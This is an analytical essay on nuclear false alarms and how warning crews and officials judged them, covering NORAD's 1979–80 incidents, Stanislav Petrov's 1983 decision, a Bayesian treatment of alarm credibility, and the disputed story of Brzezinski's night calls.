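Superiors also praise the answer "it is a fault", because it has always turned out to be correct. A fact sheet on the June 3 incident, which Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, reported that command center personnel everywhere had "performed well". This was true, but an officer who had stopped taking alarms seriously would have received the same praise that morning if he had followed the checklist. Hogarth's hiring manager could hire a few low-scoring applicants to see how they did, but nobody can arrange a real attack to test a crew.

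Calm conditions may also have made it easier for officers to recognize the alarms as false. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same false alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, because officials might have been jumpier. He objects to the confidence that Brown and others placed in "human safeguards", which the U.S. Department of Defense had described as an integral part of a warning system whose automated parts would occasionally mislead people. If Sagan is right, officers did well partly because the faults happened in calm periods, so their record is weaker evidence of how they would do in a crisis.

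It is reasonable for crews to suspect a fault first when every earlier alarm has been one. If they missed a real attack, leaders would lose the chance to get bombers off the ground and, if they had planned to launch on warning, to fire the silo-based missiles. But under that plan, a crew that believed alarms too readily would be far more dangerous than one that missed an attack, so it would be hard to argue that crews should simply become less skeptical.

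### Would an attack look different from every fault?

An officer who has seen false alarms from moon echoes, test data and faulty chips might recognize a real attack because it matched none of them, much as Klein's lieutenant recognized that a fire was abnormal.

A new fault, like a real attack, would not match the false alarms crews already know. Each of the main American false alarms was new when it happened. Before October 1960 no crew had seen the moon on a missile-warning radar, and before November 1979 none had seen a simulated mass attack on the live screens. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, emphasizes that the 1979 display was unlike the earlier false warnings. It showed the signs of an all-out attack designed to destroy command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and it appeared at more than one command post, so it did not look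 like a local glitch.

An officer who had reasoned "this is like no fault I know, so it must be an attack" would have misjudged the November 9 alarm. Wright's title goes a little too far, because the officers could tell the alarm was false by checking the display against the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. They did not rely on remembering a similar fault.

Repairs make this problem worse. Once engineers fix a fault, crews should not see it again, so knowing about it becomes much less useful. The next false alarm is more likely to come from something nobody has thought of. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another one. In July 1980 he also reported that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, so engineers could not fully explain even the fault they understood best.

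A real attack might also share features with a known fault. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, listed what the three incidents of May and June had in common. The command centers had shown different things at different times, and large numbers of missiles, such as 200 or 2,000, had suddenly appeared. Disagreement between screens is a fairly good sign of a fault, but many missiles would also appear suddenly in a massive attack. An officer who had learned the pattern from those ten days could have learned to associate both features with a fault equally well.

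Knowing the faults helps in a limited way, because a crew can quickly rule out the familiar explanations and have more time for the unfamiliar ones.

### Looking for something that hardly ever appears

In most laboratory studies of visual search, the target appears often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for an object, such as a tool, among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. When the target was rare, their performance became "disturbingly inaccurate". The researchers were concerned about screeners who look for knives in luggage or tumors in mammograms, and later studies found the same effect with luggage and medical images.

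The effect is much stronger when the target is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of these figures, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The curve cannot predict how often crews would miss a nuclear attack, because the frequency of nuclear attacks so far is zero, which has no logarithm. Even at very low frequencies above zero, the curve would predict a detection rate below zero, which is impossible. It does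 suggest that rarity would make crews more likely to miss an attack, but not by how much.

People miss rare targets for two likely reasons. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets usually make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests that they want more evidence before reporting a target. They also search for less time before deciding that there is nothing to find.

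Mistakes from answering too quickly seem easier to fix. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often see the rare target but have got used to answering quickly. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Rare targets may therefore be missed less often in jobs where people can take an answer back.

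A missile alert does give people that chance. A computer raises the alarm, so nobody has to spot a hidden shape, and officers at several command posts then look at the data and talk to one another. They probably wouldn't all miss 200 missiles on a screen, and are more likely to see them but not believe they are real. The tendency to want more evidence is therefore the more relevant finding for warning crews, and SAC's new rule of June 1980 required a version of it. How strong this tendency would be in trained officers is unknown, because volunteers and game players risk nothing when they miss a target.

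When clear targets become scarce, people can also begin to count doubtful cases as targets, an effect psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Cox's study compares this with the opposite tendency, to miss rare targets, and examines the role of feedback. Warning crews soon hear that each alarm was false. That feedback should discourage them from seeing attacks in doubtful data, but it does not keep them from dismissing too many warnings.

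In studies of choices between gambles, people who read that an outcome has a small chance tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn the odds by trying the gamble repeatedly tend to give it too little. This is partly because a rare outcome may never come up in their tries. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

A new officer knows about nuclear attack only from description, in briefings and exercises, but after several years has also worked hundreds of shifts without one. If the gambling results carry over, an attack would seem less likely with each year of service, even if the real danger had not changed. Nobody seems to have tested this on warning crews. Exercises might offset the effect, but officers know the attacks in them are not real.

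### Fake threats and the alarms they cause

Airports partly make up for the rarity of real weapons by adding pictures of fake ones to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners do not know which bags will contain a fake, and they learn at once whether they caught it. They therefore see far more weapons than passengers bring, and supervisors can measure how many each screener misses.

In laboratory experiments, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in test trials with known targets and immediate feedback, but the benefit for each target depended on how often the tests had included it. A screener who practiced on pistols might not get much better at finding explosives. Anyone designing similar tests for a nuclear warning crew would have to decide what the fake attack should look like without a real one to copy.

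A more immediate objection is that simulated attacks on live warning systems have already caused false alarms. On January 13, 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how it worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979, the Soviet system caused a similar false alarm when it processed the path of a US missile, stored for calibration, as if it were real. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

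American safeguards also failed, even after the scare of November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two mistakes. On March 5, technicians were testing a radar that was not yet in service, and its computer matched a simulated target to a real one. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later. On March 6, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test, so simulated data went out as real and NORAD held another conference.

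No forces reacted on either day. A NORAD general was monitoring both tests. Before the second, the organizers also gave all participants and users 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights at NORAD and set up an open telephone line. Everyone concerned knew at once what had happened.

The airport method is hard to copy because it requires surprise, whereas these precautions at NORAD worked because everyone knew a test was coming. A surprise test might reveal whether a crew had become too ready to dismiss alarms, but a crew that passed would report an attack. An airport screener learns from an on-screen message within seconds that the threat was a test. By the time a false report of a nuclear attack was corrected, bomber crews might already be starting their engines, and another country might be watching.

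NORAD responded by separating its tests from the live system. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request was refused for lack of funds. A separate test facility began operating in September 1980, outside the mountain that housed the command post. Keeping exercises off the live screens is also safer, but officers who take part know from the start that no attack is under way, so their answers cannot show whether they would believe a real one.

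## Judging a warning by whether an attack makes strategic sense

On September 26, 1983, the false reading came from a satellite itself, so Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in charge, could not check it against the sensors as the Americans had in 1979 and 1980. He still decided that the alarm was false. One of his main reasons was his belief that the United States would never start a nuclear war with five missiles, a belief about American strategy that he could not have learned by watching screens.

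### Five missiles from Montana

Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, at the command center for the Soviet Union's new Oko ("Eye") early-warning satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do, and that the satellites might extend this to about 30. Podvig writes that the military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982 and had seven satellites working that night.

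Shortly after midnight a siren went off and the word "launch" lit up on a large red screen. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon reported four more launches and changed the message to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he just sat and stared at the screen for a few seconds.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Operators who looked at the satellite's picture, rather than at the computer's reading of it, saw no missiles. Petrov telephoned the command post above his own and reported a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his Washington Post interview, reports that he decided less than five minutes after the alert began. He then had to wait to find out whether he was right. He told the BBC that he realized after 23 minutes that nothing had happened.

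The satellite had probably picked up sunlight. Forden and colleagues worked out that, at the moment of the alarm, the sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main US field for intercontinental missiles, as seen from the satellite. Soviet designers had chosen a grazing view of the missile fields so that the atmosphere would absorb background light. But near the equinox, high clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another.

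This is a reconstruction, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it began using a satellite over the Atlantic to view the same fields from another angle. It does not fit a detail reported by Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, that Petrov found matching readings from other Oko satellites. A mirror-like reflection should have reached only a satellite at the right angle.

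### What Petrov recognized and what he inferred

Podvig finds three reasons in Petrov's account of his decision. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even with relations so tense. He also thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Finally, the satellite system was new and its reliability was doubtful, and false alarms were known to happen in the service.

Petrov's distrust of the satellites comes closest to trained recognition. He was an engineer who had helped design and install the center (Shuster, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*). He told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that one could have passed them all in those circumstances. Someone who knows a machine that well may notice when it behaves oddly, much as Klein's lieutenant noticed that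 a fire was odd.

But Petrov had not had long to learn how the system behaved. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, as saying that the system was still undergoing trials and that its duty officers had no experience of such an effect. Petrov could have known from his background that the system made mistakes, but not what this one would look like.

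Accounts conflict about the missing visual confirmation, which should have been Petrov's best evidence. The PIR Center points out that in some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use what the operators told him, while in others he said it helped him decide. Unal and colleagues report that poor weather made a visual check impossible. The absence of visible missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm if the operators had a clear view, but no evidence if they could not have seen a missile anyway.

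The same problem affects the lack of confirmation from ground radars, which some accounts list among Petrov's reasons. Five minutes after launch, a missile from Montana would still have been below the Soviet radars' horizon, so the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack.

Korducki (2025) reports in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. He had to learn this as a fact, because nobody could have shown him real attacks of different sizes. Someone had reasoned that a sensible enemy would fire hundreds of missiles at once, because five could not destroy enough of the Soviet arsenal to prevent retaliation.

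Petrov's belief that no attack would come out of the blue was also an inference. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he said that relations with the United States could not have been worse, but that anyone who launched such an attack "would have to be completely crazy". Inferences like these depend on true premises rather than on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, which apply to intuition. Petrov would not have learned from practice at the console whether his premises were true.

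Petrov also said he had "a funny feeling in my gut", so people often describe his decision as intuitive. Unal and colleagues see in it a mixture of quick, impulsive thinking and deliberate logic. They suggest that he may not have been aware how uncertain the situation was, because people who are thinking quickly do not keep track of alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with what he said later. He gave both the BBC and Shuster odds of 50-50, and he told the Sun Journal he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

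He gave Shuster another motive, which had nothing to do with whether the missiles were real: he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. If he really thought the odds were even, he reported a false alarm because the two possible mistakes were not equally bad. His superiors heard only that the alarm was false. (These are memories from decades later, and there is no log to check them against. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping one.)

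### Would Soviet leaders have launched?

In the popular account, which the BBC gives, Petrov disobeyed his instructions by not passing on the warning, and a Soviet counterattack would have been almost certain if he had passed it on. Petrov said nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. He also thought his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm.

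In Podvig's very different account, the computer's alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov did not hold it back. He sent his own assessment after it. Two more command centers, one for the early-warning army and one for the Air Defense Forces, were between his bunker and the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that either was about to judge the attack real, or that the General Staff was considering acting on it. He thinks they would probably have recognized the alarm as false without Petrov. He told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" and thinks that, at worst, the leaders would have issued a preliminary command and waited for explosions.

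A former Soviet official whom Podvig interviewed suggested that the leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident.

Podvig's case is the stronger one because it does not rely only on people in Moscow staying calm. The radars would have provided an independent check, since real missiles would have started to appear on them about ten minutes after Petrov's call. Still, so few Soviet documents are available that the lack of evidence that the General Staff took the alarm seriously is weaker support than it would normally be. Podvig also says that the threshold for a preliminary command was "not prohibitively high". In peacetime the Soviet system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and the preliminary command would have removed that safeguard.

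The PIR Center goes further than Podvig and calls the night a routine moment that the media exaggerated. But the night led to a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defense, which is unusual for a routine moment. Petrov may have prevented a more dangerous alert, though probably not a nuclear war.

Soviet leaders also had a different view of how likely an attack was. As head of the KGB in 1981, Yuri Andropov made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). By September 1983 he was leading the country. Unal and colleagues write that the resulting intelligence reports were often inflated, which fed the fear that had prompted them. Andropov and Petrov could therefore have reached different conclusions from the same warning of five missiles without either reasoning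 badly.

### Combining the expectation with the evidence

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much an earlier expectation should affect the reading of new evidence:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds describe how likely an attack seemed before a piece of evidence arrived, and the posterior odds describe how likely it should seem afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an attack is real, divided by its probability if an attack is not real. Evidence with a ratio below 1 makes an attack less likely.

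Suppose, using made-up figures, that a real attack would always set off an alarm, that the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, and that the system produces one serious false alarm a year. In a thousand years there would be about one real alarm and a thousand false ones. An officer who hears an alarm and knows nothing else should think there is about a 0.1% chance that it is real.

Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack in the coming month to 5%. The equipment is no worse than before, so the expected number of false alarms that month is still one-twelfth. In 240 such months there would be 12 real alarms and 20 false ones. An identical alarm now has a 12 in 32 chance of being real, or 37.5%.

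The officer then sees five missiles on the screen. If a fault is 50 times as likely as an attack to produce that picture, the likelihood ratio is 1/50. The odds of an attack before the officer looked were 12 to 20, or 0.6. Multiplying them by 1/50 gives odds of 0.012, or a chance of about 1.2%.

Petrov's three reasons affect different parts of this calculation. His belief that a surprise attack was unlikely lowers the prior odds. His distrust of the satellites means he expected more false alarms. The number of missiles affects the likelihood ratio.

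If serious false alarms came as often as threat assessment conferences did in 1979 and 1980 (four in eighteen months), the probability that a warning in the crisis month is real would fall from 37.5% to about 18%. More frequent false alarms therefore make people less likely to believe any warning, whether it is false or real.

Petrov's "50-50" is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If he thought a fault was 50 times more likely than an attack to produce a five-missile warning, and still ended up at even odds, he must have started at 50 to 1 in favor of an attack, a 98% chance. Nothing in his interviews suggests that he was so sure before he considered the number of missiles. Either the number influenced him much less than the story implies, or "50-50" was just his way of saying that he did not know.

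Some scholars would object to assigning probabilities at all. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, argues that luck in nuclear near misses cannot be quantified, and criticizes a scholar who tried to calculate it as a probability. Nobody could measure a 5% chance of nuclear attack, but anyone who dismisses an alarm because it shows only five missiles is already assuming something about how often attacks and faults look like that. Writing that assumption as a number at least lets others see how much the judgment depends on it.

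### The factor of 50 is doctrine

The factor of 50 compares how often a fault would show about five missiles with how often an attack would. Past false alarms provide some evidence on faults. The American ones in 1979 and 1980 showed anything from two missiles to more than 2,000, and the Soviet one in 1983 showed five. The estimate for attacks comes entirely from what planners think an enemy would do, because there is no evidence on nuclear attacks.

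The table keeps the illustrative figures above and supposes that 40% of false alarms show about five missiles. Only the belief about attacks changes.

| Share of attacks that would begin with about five missiles | How much likelier the picture is from a fault | Chance the alarm is real, calm year | Chance the alarm is real, crisis month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 50 times | 0.002% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 4 times | 0.025% | 13% |
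| 40% | Equally likely | 0.1% | 37.5% |

In a calm year, the officer can be badly wrong about enemy strategy and still be right to doubt the alarm. In a crisis, whether to believe the alarm depends heavily on what the officer assumes about that strategy. An officer who thinks that one attack in ten might start small should believe the alarm about eleven times as readily as one who accepts the factor of 50.

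In 1983 there was already reason to think an attack might start small. Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike, which would destroy the leadership and its communications so that nobody could order a response, and which might not need hundreds of missiles. Podvig describes the backup command posts and communication missiles the Soviet Union prepared for this. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, much closer to Soviet territory. Montana would have been an odd place to launch a decapitating strike from, because its missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. Petrov's inference was therefore stronger for the launches reported to him than it would have been for launches from nearby.

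A small number of missiles is weaker evidence of a false alarm today. North Korea has far fewer missiles than the United States had in 1983, so any attack by it would be small by Petrov's standard. In 2020 the Pentagon announced that it had put low-yield warheads on some submarine missiles, to deter or answer a limited nuclear strike. A submarine that fired one or two of them would set off a warning that Petrov's training would have led him to dismiss.

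Unlike clouds, an enemy can also learn what warning crews expect and make an attack look like a harmless fault. A government that knew its opponent ignored warnings of small attacks would have a reason to begin with a small attack.

Even if a small attack is not especially improbable, there is still good reason to doubt a warning of one. Five missiles cannot destroy a large arsenal, so a country that waits to see whether they are real can usually still retaliate. Mistakenly doubting a real attack would therefore do much less harm than it would with 500 missiles. This argument supports waiting but does not show that the warning is false, and it does not apply to a decapitating strike.

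A rule based on size can also lead an officer to believe a false alarm. An officer who relied on it alone in November 1979 would have believed the all-out attack shown on NORAD's screens.

Petrov soon learned that the alarm was false, but this didn't show whether he was right that the United States wouldn't start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight had triggered the alarm, and it would have done so even if American plans had called for such an attack.

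### When people expected an attack

Air-defense crews have made the opposite mistake and shot down airliners they took for enemy aircraft. Unlike missile-warning officers, they could fire, and some believed they were about to be hit.

Twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. According to Unal and colleagues, Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American spy plane, lost it, and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, which should have raised doubts, but the order to fire came anyway. The mistake was much like those that followed, except that the Soviet crews expected a spy plane rather than an attack.

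On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes into its flight, killing all 290 people aboard. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. Crews in the Gulf therefore had a recent example of a missed attack, which nuclear warning crews have never had.

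Navy investigators found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members reported that it was descending toward them. A brief military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground, had persuaded some of them that it was a fighter. The investigators said crew members then unconsciously distorted the information to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment."

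Under Bayes's rule, an expectation of attack should count only once, in the prior odds, but on the Vincennes it counted twice because it also changed what the crew reported seeing. A high prior probability need not lead to a mistake if the evidence is good and people read it accurately. When the expectation changes how they read the evidence, their reports seem to confirm one another, and the captain takes them as separate pieces of evidence even though they all come from the same fear.

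On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had not realigned its radar correctly after moving. The radar's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so a plane leaving the airport seemed to be flying toward the city. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without permission. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide. Canada and Ukraine, which lost many citizens, have criticized the Iranian report as inadequate.

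If that report is right about the radar, the operator had bad evidence as well as a strong expectation of an attack. On a quiet day he might have wondered why a cruise missile was coming from that direction, with airliners taking off nearby, but hours after a missile attack on American bases, he expected an incoming missile.

These cases show that military crews can believe a false threat as well as dismiss one, and that they are more likely to believe it during a crisis. They are not evidence of how often missile-warning crews would make that mistake. Most recorded nuclear false alarms came in calmer conditions, but Petrov's came during a crisis, which makes his judgment that an attack was still unlikely more impressive than it would have been in an ordinary year.

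### A real missile that only looks nuclear

Sometimes the missile is real but its payload is uncertain. On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, in combat for the first time, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. Ukraine's air force at first reported an intercontinental missile attack, and the Pentagon said the design was based on the RS-26, an intercontinental missile.

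Satellites cannot detect what a warhead contains, so the heat signal from a launch barely changes the odds that the warhead is nuclear (the likelihood ratio is about 1). An observer has to rely on other evidence, such as the target, the number of missiles and anything the attacker has said beforehand.

The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had sent the United States an automatic notice 30 minutes before this launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief warning through nuclear risk reduction channels. American officers therefore had reason to expect a launch before their satellites detected one, and the flight path soon showed that the missile was not heading toward North America.

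A launch notice depends on the sender's honesty, because a government planning a nuclear strike might also announce a harmless launch. But the notice includes details that others can check, such as whether they see one missile on the announced path or thirty. It helps only if it reaches the crews who will see the launch. A message to Washington would not by itself have reassured an officer in a European country within the Oreshnik's range.

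Russian officers could face the same difficulty. The "massive launch" passage in Russia's nuclear doctrine, published two days before the Oreshnik launch, also covers non-nuclear weapons. Petrov doubted his warning partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. A large salvo of conventional missiles would not raise that doubt.

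## Senior officials told of an attack: Brzezinski and Yeltsin

Petrov could at least question the operators who were looking at the satellite's picture. Officials above the warning crew hear of an attack by telephone, often secondhand, and few have much practice judging such reports. Good records of their reactions are rare. The best come from William Odom, who joined the Pentagon's warning conferences for the White House as military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

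### One missile off Oregon

At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's command center put Odom on a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that the call had been "a very chilling experience". (The SIOP was the US nuclear war plan.) He had heard NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

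Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have called a higher conference, code-named NUCFLASH, which would have added Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the missile's expected impact time was passing, so the duty officer left the conference at its existing level.

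The passing of the impact time was strong evidence, and nobody needs training to understand it. But it comes too late for a leader who wants to act before a warhead lands. The lack of a second track was available sooner, though its value depended on what the other two radars could see. Suppose each would have picked up a real missile on that path 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both would then have missed it only 4% of the time, so the lack of a second track would have divided the odds of an attack by 25. If the path lay outside their view, the missing track would not have been evidence either way. Odom does not say which was true, but a duty officer who dealt with those radars regularly could have known from practice.

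Odom does not mention anyone asking why the Soviet Union would fire a single missile into the ocean. Petrov might have thought the oddness of such an attack was the best reason to doubt the report, although an early track can be quite wrong about where a missile will land.

NORAD's "high confidence" was also less informative than it sounded. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier another radar system, PARCS, had reported a track with high confidence. The report was accurate, but the radar was tracking a space object falling out of orbit. An official who hears "high confidence in the system" at four in the morning could easily take it to mean high confidence that an attack is under way.

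Odom knew this because he had more practice than almost anyone else at the White House. The switchboard alerted him two or three times a year, at the lowest warning level. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a seven-minute conference that ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in PARCS. He wrote that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. Presumably he meant that other sensors should already have detected a real missile. This reasoning depended on the layout of the system and was less useful in October 1979, because a coastal radar would be one of the first to detect a missile from a nearby submarine. Even with his experience, he found that night chilling.

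The White House had much better feedback on whether it could reach the right people by telephone. *Ivory Item* (Odom, 1977) describes a practice conference in which the Pentagon's duty officer had apparently forgotten to connect the White House switchboard. When Brown asked for Brzezinski, the Pentagon could not add him in time. Nine months later, in the PARCS alarm, the switchboard joined in the same minute the conference began. By October 1979 Odom could assure Brzezinski that the switchboard would have put him and Carter on the line instantly.

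But he added that they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made". This is a good argument for what the duty officer did, and it comes from someone who was on the call. One could answer that bringing in the president does not commit him to anything, and that if the missile had been real, he would have lost the few minutes of warning he had. Odom seems to have seen merit in both arguments, since he admitted to being "a little disturbed".

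His memo is unusually good evidence because he wrote it within hours, for a superior who could check it. He meant it as background for another memo on the war plan, which Brzezinski was to take to a lunch with Brown, so he may have stressed how frightening the call was. But he had little reason to misstate what the radar showed or what the duty officer did.

Nobody seems to have learned what the radar had detected. Two days later, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski that there was no sign of a malfunction. Investigators had considered a falling Soviet space object, but that now seemed less likely, and the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. Odom thought they might never find the cause. In a caption published with the documents in 2022, the National Security Archive nonetheless says that the radar had registered a space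 object. Unless the Archive had later evidence, the caption overstates what the investigators had established.

### Three calls in the night

Brzezinski's own story is far more dramatic and much harder to check. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became director of the CIA and secretary of defense, told it in his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*. Gates says he heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive reproduces the passage.

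Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he telephoned Carter. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and said that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system showed a launch.

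The journalist Eric Schlosser tells nearly the same story in a New Yorker article, but his version begins with a report of 220 missiles launched from submarines. In the excerpt in Chorus.fm's *World War Three, by Mistake*, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend a counterattack when the third call came. Schlosser sets the story on June 3, 1980, in the opening quoted by Boing Boing (2016), but the National Security Archive's 2012 account of these alarms dates it to November 9, 1979.

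The two dates can be compared with what Brown told Carter soon after each alarm and with other records.

| Detail of the story | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Three in the morning | Brown gives no time of day | A White House memo says "early morning" |
| 250 missiles (Gates) or 220 (Schlosser) | More than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's screen | 200, then 220, on the Pentagon's screen |
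| 2,200 missiles | 1,400, according to an Archive headline | 2,020 on SAC's screen |
| Time for three calls | Officers ruled the alarm false in under six minutes | The alarm lasted about half an hour |
| Cause | Test data, close to the "exercise tapes" in Gates's account | A faulty chip, as in Schlosser's account |

If the calls took place as described, June 3 seems the better date. Three calls and a wait for confirmation would barely fit into the November alarm, especially since officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies within the first minute. The match with Schlosser's 220 missiles is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed, not submarine missiles in flight. Schlosser may also have taken the number from the official records, so the match may not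 be independent evidence.

The main argument for November is Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. But Brzezinski could not have known the cause while he was waiting for the phone call. He or Gates must have learned of the tapes afterward, when the press was reporting them, and could have linked them to the wrong night.

Papers from the time show that Odom was on the June conference but do not settle whether he woke Brzezinski. A headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 collection on the alarms quotes him on the June call: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". "Eerie" is a rather mild word if he had just told Brzezinski that 2,200 missiles were coming, though people do understate such things. A White House memo of June 6 refers to the June 3 conference without mentioning a call to Brzezinski, but it is only a few lines long, so the omission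 proves little. According to a covering note by Brzezinski, Carter read a fact sheet about the incident on June 5 and had two questions, but Brzezinski could have told him about it earlier.

The November papers don't mention a call either. In the report that Odom forwarded to Brzezinski, Brown explained that the officers saw no need for a missile attack conference, the level that would have included the president. A private call from Odom would not have been part of that procedure, so Brown could have left it out or not known about it.

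The date of Odom's call to Brzezinski bears on whether officials misled the public. After the November alarm, sources told the New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to justify notifying top officials. The Archive assumed that Odom had called that night and treated the sources' statement as misleading. If the call came in June, the sources may have been telling the truth.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was worried by such reports and complained to Carter that nobody had informed the president, the defense secretary or any other responsible official. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. If Odom had woken Brzezinski only days before, one might expect him to point out that Brezhnev was wrong. He didn't do so in that memo, although the American reply did call the Soviet message "inaccurate".

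People can clearly remember being afraid but be wrong about the date, the numbers and the cause. Odom was on frightening calls in October 1979 and June 1980, and a much larger scare occurred between them. He or Brzezinski could have merged parts of these events over the years. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the story doesn't perfectly fit any single night. Gates's memoir is good evidence that Brzezinski told such a story, but much weaker evidence of what Odom said to him and when.

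### What Brzezinski had to go on

If Gates's version is accurate, Brzezinski had decided how the United States should respond before he knew whether there was an attack. This somewhat resembles Klein's recognition-primed decision, because one action came to mind and Gates does not describe Brzezinski weighing others. But a fireground commander knows a typical response from earlier fires. Nobody had ever responded to a nuclear attack, so Brzezinski's response must have come from doctrine and his own earlier thinking. He may also have imagined carrying out the response, as Klein's commanders do, but Gates does not say so.

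Brzezinski was sensible to ask for confirmation, and in the story this prevented a call to Carter. But the second call raised the number of missiles from 250 to 2,200 without necessarily adding better evidence. If both numbers came from the same faulty data, the larger attack was no more likely to be real than the smaller one. Most people would still find the second report more convincing, because it seems to confirm the first and describes the all-out attack they have been taught to expect. Only the third call reported what other sensors showed.

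The story also leaves out the doubts that, according to Brown, the officers on duty in June had from the start. If Brzezinski came within a minute of calling the president, he had not heard those doubts. Odom may not have heard them either, or he may have reported the number of missiles without mentioning them. Or the story may have grown more dramatic in the retelling. If the doubts were not passed on, even a highly skilled warning crew would have been of little use to Brzezinski in those few minutes.

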